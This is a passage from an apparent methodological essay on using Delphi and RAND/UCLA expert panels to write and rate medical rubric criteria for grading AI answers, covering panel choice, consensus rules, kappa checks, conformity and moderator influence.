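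A panel drawn from one specialty is likely to produce too many criteria that ask for what that specialty cares about. A urologist will want the urine test, and an allergist will want a careful history of the penicillin reaction. Each request is reasonable, but nobody on such a panel will say that the patient doesn't need to read about it today. Most rubric criteria already reward adding something to the response, so the panel could easily make that imbalance worse.

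*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) compared the 16 groups from the English experiment that met in person. Ratings were spread about as widely in the GP-only groups as in the mixed ones. This is reassuring for developers who worry that a mixed panel would disagree more. It also means that close agreement within a panel is no evidence that a panel with a different mix of members would agree with it.

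### Three panels with the same list

Repeating the whole consensus process with different people directly tests how much the result depends on who is invited. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, did this for coronary revascularisation and hysterectomy. Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three nine-member panels for each procedure by random sampling within specialties. Each panel independently rated the same scenarios. The researchers then compared which scenarios the panels classed as inappropriate, to detect overuse, and, for revascularisation only, which they classed as necessary, to detect underuse.

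| What the panels classified | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation: inappropriate or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation: necessary or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy: inappropriate or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

Kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

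A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Correcting for chance matters most when one classification is rare. If two panels each class a random 5% of scenarios as inappropriate, they will still agree on about 90% of the list, because both will usually choose "not inappropriate". This is why 95% agreement on coronary procedures can correspond to a kappa of only 0.52.

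Fitch and colleagues interpret these results as showing that reliability was good for coronary revascularisation and less than adequate for hysterectomy. They suggest that the method works best where panels have solid evidence to extrapolate from. That is plausible, but the kappas for overuse were almost identical for the two procedures. The clearest difference in the table is that the coronary panels' judgements of what is necessary reproduced well, but their judgements of what is inappropriate reproduced only moderately.

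Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's ratings to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, and the share classed as necessary varied by 20%. If 10 operations in a group of patients were inappropriate by the most lenient panel's ratings, about 20 would be inappropriate by the strictest panel's. For some patients, then, the classification depended on which nine experts were on the panel. The researchers concluded that the ratings can help to compare populations but should not be used by themselves to decide an individual's care.

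The difference between the scenario results and the patient results matters for rubrics. Panels that agree on nearly every line of a list can still differ greatly in practice if the few disputed lines cover many patients. Disagreements over scattered case-specific criteria may average out during training, but a panel's decision on one shared criterion, such as when to advise emergency care, will push the model the same way every time that criterion applies.

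The high kappa for necessity also suggests that different panels would agree more on what an answer must include than on what it should be penalised for including, though this evidence comes from a single procedure. If this holds for rubrics, developers should check the penalties especially carefully.

### A split-panel check

A second panel is the most direct test of whether a set of criteria reflects the profession or only the people invited. Few developers could repeat the work for a whole rubric, but a smaller check needs only 14 experts:

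1. Select all the shared criteria and a random sample of the case-specific ones.
2. Sort the experts by specialty, then assign them at random within each specialty to two panels of seven.
3. Give both panels the same evidence summary, definitions and instructions, and keep them from discussing the list with each other. Use separate moderators if possible, because one who has heard the first panel's arguments may carry them into the second meeting.
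4. Apply the same inclusion rule, written in advance, to each panel's ratings.

Suppose the panels rate 60 criteria, with these results:

| | Panel B keeps | Panel B drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel A keeps** | 34 | 6 |
| **Panel A drops** | 4 | 16 |

The panels agree on 50 of the 60 criteria, or 83%. Panel A keeps 40 and panel B keeps 38, so chance agreement is (40/60 × 38/60) + (20/60 × 22/60), or about 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.83 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.63.

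That falls between the overuse and underuse results of Shekelle and colleagues. A kappa near 0.5 or below should worry the developer, because it is no better than the agreement on overuse, and those ratings varied twofold when applied to patients. With only 60 criteria the estimate is rough, so the developer should also look closely at the ten disputed items.

Some disagreements between panels will be borderline. Fitch and colleagues report that when a Spanish coronary panel met again to review 90 apparent inconsistencies among its roughly 2,000 ratings, most were borderline cases in which one or two panellists could have changed the result. A criterion with a median of 7 in one panel and 6 in the other is probably of this kind. Medians of 8 and 3 show a substantial disagreement, and one of these on a heavily weighted safety criterion is more serious than several borderline differences about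 tone.

The developer can then build a rubric from each panel's choices and score the same set of real answers with both. For training, it matters most whether the two rubrics rank the answers to a prompt in the same order. If the rankings often differ, the choice of panel is changing what the model learns, even if kappa is fairly high. Another meeting to settle the disputed criteria may be unnecessary if the rankings nearly always match.

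Developers who can't recruit a second panel can split the ratings they already have by specialty, as Herrin and colleagues did, and compare the groups. First-round ratings are best for this because panellists gave them before hearing one another. Developers can also count how many decisions would change if they left one specialty out. Groups of three or four give unstable medians, so this method will exaggerate the differences somewhat, but it takes almost no extra work.

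Both versions have the same weakness, because two panels drawn from one list of nominees will share whatever is peculiar to that list. If every expert works at a teaching hospital in one country, both panels may approve advice that a rural patient can't follow. Recruiting the second panel through a different society or in a different country is a harder and more informative test. Even then, both panels can agree and be wrong, since agreement between experts is not evidence about what happens to patients.

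### The single author as a panel of one

A sceptic could take these results as a reason not to use a panel. If the outcome depends on who the panellists are, the procedure may only make the preferences of whoever accepted the invitation look formal.

But a single author also has a specialty, and nothing in the studies suggests that a vascular surgeon writing alone would favour surgery less than three vascular surgeons on a panel would. Her leanings go straight into the rubric, with no other ratings to reveal them. Herrin and colleagues could measure the surgeons' leaning only because six other doctors had rated the same scenarios. Shah and colleagues found the differences between their paired clinicians in the same way.

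Khodyakov and colleagues give the standard reason for trusting a group over one expert, that it draws on several people's knowledge while the structure limits dominant personalities and groupthink. That reason is weaker when the members all share a bias, because taking the median of nine urologists' ratings won't remove a preference common to urologists. Such a panel might do more harm than a single author, since other developers are more likely to reuse a list labelled a consensus. Publishing each panellist's specialty with the anonymous ratings would let those developers look for the bias.

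## Rating criteria by Delphi questionnaire

The simplest way to collect ratings from a panel is to send every panellist the list of criteria. Panellists in a Delphi study never meet, so the questionnaire and the summary they receive between rounds have to replace the discussion they would have at a meeting.

### The first questionnaire

A developer who has already drafted candidate criteria can skip the open round and start with ratings. The questionnaire gives the prompt, the evidence summary and the definitions, then lists the criteria, each with a scale and a box for comments. A workable question is "How important is it that an answer to this prompt does this?", where 1 means "not important" and 9 means "essential".

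Health researchers often use scales of 5 to 9 points. Khodyakov and colleagues point out that nine points may be too fine for some studies, and that the choice of scale can affect whether a panel reaches consensus. However, a nine-point scale lets the developer apply the RAND/UCLA disagreement rule to the same ratings later. One rating and a comment for each criterion are usually enough. If panelists rated importance, clarity and possible harm separately, a list of 40 criteria would require 120 ratings from each of them in every round.

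Panellists also need a way to skip criteria they can't judge, such as the i-CONSENT panel's "Don't know" option. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe an experiment by Jolson and Rossow in which separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel estimated facts over several rounds. The panels became more accurate on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. A panellist who has to rate a criterion outside her field will probably guess in the first round and copy the group in the second.

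### What panellists see before they rate again

Suppose ten panellists are rating criteria for the prompt about a two-month-old baby with a fever. One candidate is "asks how the parent measured the temperature". Five panellists think it is close to essential, and five think it hardly matters. Before the second round, a panellist who gave it a 3 might receive this summary:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Criterion** | Asks how the parent measured the temperature |
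| **Your rating** | 3 |
| **The group's ratings** | 1–3: five people; 4–6: nobody; 7–9: five people |
| **Reasons for low ratings** | A baby this young needs to be seen whatever the thermometer was. The question holds the parent up. |
| **Reasons for high ratings** | Forehead strips are unreliable. The hospital will ask anyway. |

The summary shows the full spread of ratings because panellists who saw only the median, 5, might think it was the group's opinion, even though nobody gave that rating.

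The comments also show that the criterion is ambiguous. The low raters imagined a question that the parent has to answer before hearing what to do, and the high raters imagined one that comes afterwards. The organisers could reword it as "asks how the parent measured the temperature, after telling them to get the baby seen". If the second-round ratings are then closer together, the new wording is probably the reason, and perhaps nobody changed their mind. The organisers should therefore treat a reworded criterion as a new item, tell panellists what changed, and leave its first-round ratings out of any comparison between rounds.

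### Stability, consensus and when to stop

Organisers may stop when the ratings are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a fixed number of rounds. Ratings are stable when they have stopped changing from one round to the next, and the panel has reached consensus when they are close together. Either can occur without the other. The table illustrates this with two possible second rounds in which the panel rates the original wording of the thermometer criterion again. Panellists are listed in the same order throughout, and average movement is the average size of the change in their ratings, ignoring direction.

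| | Ratings from the ten panellists | Ratings of 7–9 | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 5 of 10 | – |
| **Second round: stability without consensus** | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5 of 10 | 0.2 points |
| **Second round: consensus without stability** | 7, 7, 8, 8, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 10 of 10 | 2.6 points |

In the stable case, the panellists have read each other's reasons and kept their views, so another round would probably produce the same split. In the other case, everyone now supports the criterion, but half the panel has just moved by four or five points, and only a third round could show whether they meant the change.

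The developer has to measure how each person's rating changes between rounds. If the five supporters and the five opponents had swapped sides, there would still be five ratings of 7–9, and the totals would show no change.

Stable disagreement is a good reason to stop running rounds. Rowe and Wright warn that panellists may have sound reasons for settling on different answers, and that running more rounds to force agreement would be a mistake. There is little evidence on the best number of rounds. Of two studies that Rowe and Wright cite, one found that accuracy improved up to the fourth round, and the other that it improved up to the third and then fell. They suggest three structured rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues consider two or three enough for most studies, because further rounds lose panellists and may push the rest to agree just to finish.

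Two rounds are enough for most rubric criteria, with a third for those whose ratings are still changing or that the organisers reworded. Panels should not stop re-rating each criterion as soon as it reaches consensus, because a doubtful criterion would then have several chances to pass and could not lose its consensus in a later round.

### How the definition changes the result

*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* includes the ratings of one real item over three rounds. The share of the panel who strongly agreed with it went from 50% to 70% and then to 67%. If the rule were that 70% must strongly agree, the item would have passed in the second round and failed in the third. If "agree" also counted, it would have scored 92% in the first round and 100% in the other two. A developer who picked the rule after seeing these numbers could justify either keeping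 or dropping the item.

Many Delphi studies leave room to define consensus after seeing the ratings. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. About 98 claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. At most 72 set their definition before collecting ratings, and the number may well be lower.

A usable definition of consensus has to specify more than a percentage. "75% agreement" could mean that 75% of panellists rated the criterion 7 or more, or that 75% of ratings fell in the same third of the scale. The second meaning would also count agreement that the criterion is worthless. The developer should also decide in advance whether to calculate the percentage from everyone who joined the panel or only those who answered the last round, and how to treat "can't judge" responses.

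Sul and Kim, in *Consensus on the Potential of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), did set their thresholds in advance. They asked Korean experts to rate 84 statements about language models in medicine on a five-point scale, and kept only statements that passed three tests. The first was the content validity ratio, which measures how many panellists gave a 4 or 5:

**content validity ratio = (number rating 4 or 5 − half the panel) ÷ half the panel**

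Sixteen panellists answered the final round, so at least 12 of them had to give a 4 or 5 to meet the threshold of 0.49, because (12 − 8) ÷ 8 = 0.5. The other two tests used the interquartile range, the distance between the top and bottom of the middle half of the ratings. Half of this range could be no more than 0.5, and 1 − (range ÷ median) had to be at least 0.75.

Statements often passed one test but failed another. The statement about help with sorting and prioritising patients had enough high ratings to pass the first test but failed the others because its ratings were too widely spread. At least five more statements, including one on data security standards, failed in the same way. A simple percentage rule would have kept all of them. Two statements about benefits, on cost savings and better health outcomes, had ratings that were close enough together but not high enough, so a rule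 based only on spread would have counted them as consensus.

### Where the Korean panel failed to agree

The panel had 20 members, of whom 17 answered the first round. It kept 52 of the 84 statements, but very unevenly:

| Topic | Statements rated | Statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Possible uses | 15 | 14 |
| Benefits | 13 | 10 |
| Risks | 21 | 5 |
| Requirements for reliable systems | 14 | 13 |
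| Requirements for safe use | 21 | 10 |

The experts agreed much more on what language models could do than on what might go wrong. They kept misinformation from hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) as a risk, with an average rating of 4.31. But no more than half gave a 4 or 5 to security vulnerabilities or to misdiagnosis from inaccurate results. Sul and Kim suggest that panellists differed in how well they knew the technology and how much risk they would tolerate.

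Another explanation is that the panel had little chance to converge on risks. In the first round, panellists answered open questions about uses, benefits and risks, and the researchers turned the answers into statements for the second round. Panellists therefore rated 51 of the 84 statements only once, with no earlier ratings to compare against. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also rated the possible uses only once and agreed on 14 of 15.

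The study's stability test couldn't help here. It divided the standard deviation of the second-round ratings by their mean and required a result below 0.5. This measures how much the ratings varied within one round, not how much they changed between rounds. All 84 statements passed, but the test is easy to pass. A statement that eight panellists rated 2 and the other eight rated 5 would have passed with a result of about 0.44.

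These were statements about a technology, not criteria for an answer, so the percentages won't carry over to a rubric, but the pattern may. If panels agree less easily on dangers than on benefits, a consensus threshold will remove more penalties than rewards, worsening the imbalance towards added content that Mahmoud and colleagues found. A developer should count how many criteria of each kind the threshold removes, and reconsider the penalties that failed because panellists disagreed rather than because they gave low ratings.

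### Whether repeated rounds improve judgement

Norman Dalkey, one of the method's developers at RAND, tested it on questions with known answers. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes 11 experiments in which students, mostly from UCLA, estimated figures from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. After each round, the students saw the group's median and quartiles and estimated again. The median's accuracy improved on 89 questions, fell on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Thinking again without feedback didn't help. One group that tried it improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and another improved on four and got worse on seven.

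Dalkey's explanation was that students who kept their first answer tended to be closer to the truth than those who changed. When the others moved towards the middle of the group, the average moved towards the better-informed students, which accounted for part of the improvement. The rest seemed to come from knowledge that they had but hadn't used the first time.

The students' answers converged faster than their accuracy improved. In the first round, questions with more widely spread answers had larger errors on average, though the correlation for individual questions was only 0.26. After feedback, the same spread came with larger errors than before. Agreement before panellists see each other's answers is therefore better evidence of accuracy than agreement afterwards, and developers should publish the first-round spread alongside the final one.

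Dalkey also asked students how confident they were. The group's average confidence on a question indicated how accurate its answer was, so low average confidence could mark rubric criteria that need a better evidence summary. But selecting the most confident students didn't produce a more accurate group, and Khodyakov and colleagues cite later research in which weighting answers by confidence made results worse.

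Later comparisons mostly favoured Delphi. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted 12 studies in which it beat a simple average of separate judgements, two in which it lost and two in which the methods tied. It beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. It is less certain that the feedback produced these gains. In their 2001 chapter, Rowe and Wright cite two studies, by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and others, in which groups with feedback did no better than, or did worse than, groups that estimated again without it.

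Sackman, Delphi's harshest critic, was also at RAND. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he judged the method against professional standards for questionnaires and scientific standards for experiments on people. He called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted users to replace it with rigorous questionnaire methods until experiments had established Delphi's principles.

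Defenders replied that the experiments had not tested Delphi as its inventors intended. Rowe and Wright (1996) noted that Sackman and others had objected to the lack of evaluation and the poor conduct of early studies, but that more recent evaluations were also flawed. Laboratory studies tended to use students instead of experts and to give them only a mean or median, without reasons. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that the few validation studies often leave out the relevant conditions.

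This defence also weakens the 12 wins, which can't count for much if a laboratory Delphi is too unlike the real method for its failures to count. Sackman's demand that users stop altogether seems too strong, since a developer without a Delphi panel will probably rely on a single author, whose choices have no better validation. A developer can easily meet his demand for better questionnaires by testing the wording on a few clinicians and then asking some panellists to rate a handful of criteria twice, weeks apart.

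### From facts to criteria

Dalkey could look up how many telephones Africa had, but there is no reference work that settles whether an answer to a worried parent should ask about the thermometer. His explanation for the improvement depends on the question having a correct answer. A student who sticks to a factual estimate may know something the others don't. An expert who sticks to a rating of 9 may also know something, or she may work in a hospital where everyone asks that question. If the rest of the panel moves towards her, the ratings will converge either way, but there is a reason to think they have improved only if she knows something the others don't.

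Dalkey said that his experiments dealt only with factual judgements. For value judgements, he proposed three checks on whether a group is estimating anything. The ratings shouldn't be spread evenly across the scale or split between its two ends, they should converge after feedback, and two similar groups should reach similar results. The third is the split-panel check described under choice of panel. Convergence is the least useful check, because social pressure could also produce it.

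Some of the evidence may still apply, because a rating usually rests partly on facts. Whether asking about forehead strips is worth the reader's time is a judgement, but it depends partly on whether the strips miss fevers. When a comment depends on a fact, the organisers can look it up between rounds and add the answer to the summary. This might work better than the feedback in the experiments, since Dalkey gave his students only more opinions and never tested the effect of factual information.

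### Biases and how they show in the ratings

Panellists may move towards the reported median without having learned anything. In Dalkey's data, how far a student moved her answer depended much more on its distance from the median than on its distance from the truth. Carpenter and colleagues saw a similar tendency among clinicians.

When panellists move their ratings towards the reported median, they can push a criterion over a threshold without changing the median itself. Suppose ten panellists give ratings of 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, and 60% of the ratings are 7 or more. If the four lowest raters all move to 7, the median stays the same but the share of ratings at 7 or more rises to 100%. Ratings that change to the reported median or a point next to it, with no new comments, are a sign of conformity.

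The remedy with the most support is to show participants the group's reasons. In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared forecasters who saw the group's averages, only its reasons, or neither. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but the changes they made tended to increase accuracy, and they improved most as a group. An earlier study by Best also supported adding reasons to averages.

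Dalkey found no such benefit. When he asked students with outlying answers for their reasons and sent these back with the median and quartiles, accuracy improved no more than it did without the reasons. Perhaps students guessing at almanac figures had few reasons worth reading, or perhaps they paid more attention to the median and quartiles. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking every panellist for reasons, not only those with outlying answers, because people can give the same rating on different grounds. Dalkey also suggested telling each person only where they stood in the group, so that they had no median to aim for, but he had not yet tested this.

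People sometimes move towards the group's rating for good reasons, not just to conform. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* looked at three surveys in which health professionals and patients rated the importance of outcomes that cancer trials could measure. The researchers asked for a reason whenever someone's rating crossed an importance threshold, and found that people often changed their ratings because they had tried to see the outcome from someone else's position. A doctor who learns that parents care about a plain opening sentence has a good reason to raise her rating for that criterion. People can invent respectable reasons afterwards, but asking takes little effort and gives the developer an explanation as well as a number.

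Dropout can increase agreement even if no panellist changes their mind. If nine of twelve panellists support a criterion, support is 75%. If two of the three opponents then drop out, support rises to 90%. Rowe and Wright report that panellists tend to leave after each round, but they regard it as an open question who leaves. It might be the least competent panellists or just the busiest. The evidence therefore doesn't show that dissenters are more likely to leave than other panellists.

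A developer can check whether the panellists who left differed from those who stayed by comparing the two groups' first-round ratings. The developer can also keep each missing panellist's first rating in the final count. If that changes the result, the result depended on who dropped out. Short questionnaires and few rounds are the obvious way to keep panellists, and the summary should make clear that minority views are welcome.

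The organisers' wording may also influence the ratings. "Checks how the parent took the temperature" and "questions the parent about their thermometer" describe the same behaviour, but the second sounds like an accusation. Rowe and Wright advise balanced questions with short definitions and no emotive terms or irrelevant information. Khodyakov and colleagues say that the organisers' expertise and impartiality could affect the outcome, and Sul and Kim acknowledge that their closed questions may have shaped the consensus they found. These are cautions from experienced researchers, not measurements of how much wording matters.

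Wording problems are easiest to see in the comments, when panellists with opposite ratings describe different behaviours. A stronger check would be to split a pilot group at random and give each half a different wording of the same criterion. A large difference between the halves' ratings would show that the wording affected them, though small groups will differ somewhat by chance.

Panels may also agree most easily on vague criteria, though the evidence for this is indirect. The Korean panel kept "ensuring the reliability of output results" and "establishing quality assessment criteria", each with an average rating of 4.56, but rejected mandatory digital watermarks and independent storage locations. But it gave its highest rating, 4.81, to two quite specific uses, writing patient leaflets and translating medical documents, and failed to agree on the very general benefit of reducing medical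 errors, so vagueness clearly isn't enough for a statement to pass.

Panellists will probably all rate a bland rubric criterion 8 or 9 in the first round and leave the comment box empty, but they could respond the same way to an obviously necessary one, such as "Asks for urgent medical assessment". The trial grading of real answers at the drafting stage is more informative than these ratings. If every answer met the criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect which answers training favours, although it may still be worth keeping in case a later version of the model stops meeting it.

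## Rating criteria with a RAND/UCLA panel

A Delphi questionnaire can show that panellists disagree about a criterion, but if their comments are brief, the organisers may never learn why. In the RAND/UCLA method, panellists meet between two rounds of private rating, so they can ask one another to explain their ratings.

### The private first ratings

Organisers send each panellist the list of scenarios with the definitions, the literature review and the instructions, and usually allow four to six weeks. According to Fitch and colleagues, the review takes 5 to 10 hours to read, and a panellist used to the list can rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour. Panellists work alone and usually don't know who else is on the panel.

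Each panellist rates the procedure for each scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and a 9 means the opposite. Harms include illness, death, pain, anxiety and time off work, but not financial cost. A 5 can mean either that the benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist can't judge.

Under the instructions, each panellist gives her own judgement, not a guess at what other experts would say, and pictures an average patient seeing an average doctor in an average hospital. Fitch and colleagues give the example of a panellist who would recommend angioplasty instead of bypass surgery because the heart surgeons at his own hospital are poor. That may be the right choice there, but it shouldn't affect a rating that other hospitals will use.

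### The rating sheet and the meeting

At the meeting, each panellist receives a personal sheet with the number of people who gave each rating and a mark beside her own. Suppose nine panellists have rated "advises follow-up within 48 hours" for the woman with the leftover amoxicillin. A panellist who gave it a 2 would see this:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Panellists** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
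| **Rating** | 1 | 2* | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The sheet doesn't show who gave each rating or why, but panellists can explain their ratings aloud if they wish. The moderator has a separate document that lists who gave each rating.

The meeting lasts one or two days. After the panel discusses a chapter of the list, each member privately re-rates every item in it, even if their opinion hasn't changed. The moderator concentrates on items with widely spread ratings and on patterns that look illogical. For example, a panel might support a heart procedure when the heart's pumping is moderately weak but be uncertain when it is stronger or weaker. The moderator would ask whether there is a clinical reason for this.

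Moderators tell the panelists at the start that they don't have to agree. Consensus conferences at the US National Institutes of Health, by contrast, continued until the participants had agreed on a written statement, and people who have to agree on a text often settle for a vague one.

### Misreadings and real disagreements

The discussion is meant to show whether differing ratings come from different clinical opinions or from fatigue and misunderstanding. In the follow-up example, a GP who gave the criterion a 2 might explain that most women with these symptoms recover quickly and don't need a routine appointment. An emergency doctor who gave it an 8 had read it as advice to come back if treatment wasn't working. The moderator then asks the panel to rate the two meanings separately. The panellists are in the same order in each row:

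| Criterion | Ratings | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Advises follow-up within 48 hours | 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7 |
| Tells her to contact a clinician again if she is no better after 48 hours of treatment | 8, 7, 8, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 |
| Tells her to book a check-up within 48 hours even if she is better | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4 | 2 |

The panel's members agree about both versions without having changed their minds, although they had looked divided before. With the old wording, a model could have earned the points by sending every woman to an appointment the panel considers unnecessary.

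A criterion requiring a urine test before any antibiotic could produce a real disagreement. The urologists and GPs might agree on what it means and read the same studies, yet still split between ratings of 8 and 3. When no evidence could settle a dispute, Fitch and colleagues advise the moderator to move on and let the second ratings record the disagreement.

Coulter, Whitley and colleagues (2018), in *Determining the Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation and Mobilization for Chronic Neck Pain*, describe similar fixes at a RAND panel meeting. The panellists removed scenarios that combined a definite nerve root problem with normal advanced scans, because they decided that these details contradicted each other. They also replaced a cumbersome phrase about risk factors with "no history or signs of red flags" and agreed on what would count as a red flag.

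Moderators shouldn't split or reword items too readily. Fitch and colleagues report that panellists sometimes ask for a new category, then realise after more discussion that it wouldn't affect their ratings.

### Necessity

Organisers who also want to know which procedures are necessary, meaning that doctors must offer them, run a third round, usually by post, on the items that the panel found appropriate. Panellists again use a 1 to 9 scale, and a procedure has to meet four conditions to count as necessary. Each has a fairly close equivalent for a rubric:

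| Condition for a procedure | Equivalent for an answer |
|---|---|
| It is appropriate | The answer is better for including the behaviour |
| Not offering it would be improper care | An answer without it would be a poor one |
| It has a reasonable chance of helping the patient | It has a reasonable chance of helping the reader |
| The expected benefit isn't small | The expected benefit isn't small |

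The last two conditions exclude different procedures. A procedure with few risks but little chance of working can be appropriate, and so can one with a certain but minor benefit, but neither is necessary. Reminding the parent of a feverish baby to keep offering feeds might be appropriate, but the referral is necessary.

Fitch and colleagues recommend sending out the necessity forms within a month, while panellists still remember the discussion. Staff on a European endoscopy panel processed the first day's ratings overnight so that the panel could rate necessity the next morning. A Swedish heart panel rated necessity twice, first by post and then after a discussion. Rating necessity twice would be worth doing for the few rubric criteria that carry the most weight.

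### How ratings changed on the neck pain panel

The RAND panel on neck pain had 11 members, including five chiropractors and a neurologist who was also a chiropractor. They rated manipulation, a controlled thrust to the joints of the neck, and mobilisation, a slower movement that usually stays within the joint's normal range. For every scenario, they rated each treatment once assuming the patient had received no other adequate care, and once assuming other conservative care had failed. The first ratings took most panellists about three hours at home, and the meeting took eight hours.

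Coulter and colleagues counted agreement when at least eight ratings fell in the same third of the scale, and disagreement when at least four fell in the bottom third and at least four in the top third. These are the results for the 165 scenarios whose wording stayed the same:

| Treatment | Agreement, first to second ratings | Disagreement, first to second ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation, no other adequate care | 13.3% to 37.0% | 3.0% to 1.2% |
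| Manipulation, no other adequate care | 23.0% to 33.3% | 3.0% to 0.6% |
| Mobilisation, other care failed | 26.7% to 43.6% | 2.4% to 2.4% |
| Manipulation, other care failed | 26.7% to 38.8% | 3.6% to 0.6% |

Agreement rose in all four cases, but the panel also lost agreement on some items. It reached new agreement on 119 of the 660 items (165 scenarios rated four ways), but the number of items with agreement rose by only 104, so it must have lost agreement on 15 others. For mobilisation after other care had failed, there were four disagreements both before and after the meeting. Coulter and colleagues report that four items changed to disagreement, so the panel must have resolved the original four and found four new ones. New disagreements can be a good result, because panellists may have agreed at first only because they were picturing different patients.

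The average median rating didn't change for manipulation and fell for mobilisation. The panellists' ratings converged without becoming more favourable to the treatments, so it seems unlikely that the chiropractors simply persuaded the others.

Even after the meeting, between 54% and 66% of items in each row showed neither agreement nor disagreement, so a developer should be careful about describing a criterion as agreed just because the panel didn't disagree about it. The study had no comparison group that rated twice without meeting, so some of the change may have come from seeing the group's ratings or from rating the same items again.

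### Online panels

Running the panel online avoids travel and makes it easier to recruit busy experts. *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels* (Sparks, Klamerus and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 online studies published between 2009 and 2019. Among the nine that reported how many people gave first ratings, the median was 42, several times the size of an in-person panel.

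Only five of these studies used the whole procedure. Five didn't report giving panellists any feedback after the first ratings, only six reported a discussion, and only eight reported a second round of ratings. A study with no discussion is closer to a Delphi study, and one with a single round is just a survey. Developers who say they used an online RAND/UCLA panel should specify which steps they carried out.

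Five of the six discussions were anonymous, and panellists could join them at different times. The sixth was a live webinar in which participants could identify one another. Anonymity probably makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague, but exchanging messages slowly makes it hard to discover that two people have read a criterion differently. In one study, panellists said they would have liked more time to discuss ideas in a conference call. Sparks and colleagues reviewed how researchers ran and reported these panels, so we can't tell from their review whether online ratings match those from a meeting.

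A call can also supplement a meeting. Chrouser, Fowler and colleagues (2024), in *Urinary Retention Evaluation and Catheterization Algorithm for Adult Inpatients*, had 11 clinicians rate ways to manage hospital patients who couldn't empty their bladders. After the first ratings, the panel held a conference call to clarify the scenarios, and then met in person. Rubric developers could use a call to find misreadings and keep the meeting for remaining disputes. The call was also meant to reduce disagreement, however, and developers should drop that aim if they want to know where experts differ.

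### What can go wrong at the meeting

Delphi's inventors avoided meetings because they feared that the group would distort people's judgement. Fitch and colleagues reply that good leadership can largely control this bias. They base this on experience with the method and on research into groups, but the study they cite as an example is a pilot project in which panels revised the relative values of doctors' work. That is thin support for a claim about clinical ratings, and Fitch and colleagues use the method themselves. The aneurysm panel that Herrin and colleagues analysed provides somewhat better evidence. Its surgeons and other doctors still differed after they had met, so neither group had simply given way to the other.

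The private second rating is the main protection against a dominant speaker, because a panellist who has lost the argument can still circle the number she believes in. Moderators can also call on other people, restate their views and avoid eye contact with the person who talks too much. Fitch and colleagues warn that open confrontation almost always makes things worse. Quieter members, such as GPs among specialists, may need encouragement to speak, which the moderator can give by looking at them after asking a general question or by talking to them over coffee. Afterwards, the developer can check whether several panellists moved to the rating of whoever spoke most, even though the wording and the evidence hadn't changed.

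The moderator may have more influence than any panellist, because she chooses which items to discuss, knows who gave each rating and can cite studies. Fitch and colleagues prefer a doctor who doesn't specialise in the procedure. They also suggest that the moderator help with the literature review, which would make her better informed but also give her influence over the evidence. The two researchers who led the neck pain discussion, one of them a chiropractor, were also responsible for the original list. They must have known the material well, but panellists may have found it awkward to criticise the list in front of them.

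Developers can limit this influence by deciding how to choose the items for discussion before the first ratings arrive. They could include every item with disagreement and every item whose median is close to a cut-off. Moderators should also question outliers without identifying them as outliers. For example, "What are your thoughts here?" is better than asking a panelist why she rated an item differently from everyone else.

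Long lists tire panellists. The neck pain panel re-rated 186 scenarios four ways in eight hours, which left less than 40 seconds per rating, including discussion. Tired panellists may contradict themselves, for example by supporting an operation after a negative stress test but opposing it after a positive one. Two studies that Fitch and colleagues cite found few such inconsistencies. When the Spanish heart panel met again to review its own inconsistencies, the members agreed unanimously to change some classifications, nearly always in the procedure's favour. The changes may have been right, but a private vote would have been better evidence that each member agreed with them.

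It helps to start with a short, easy chapter and to take a break after each one. At five minutes each, the 73 shared criteria in *ClinConsensus* would take about six hours, enough to fill a day's meeting.

### Whether the ratings are right

Researchers can rarely check a panel's ratings against trial results, but they could for carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck and prevent strokes. When a panel rated the operation in 1984, only one randomised trial existed, and six more followed over the next 14 years. Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998) compared the ratings with the later trials in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none.

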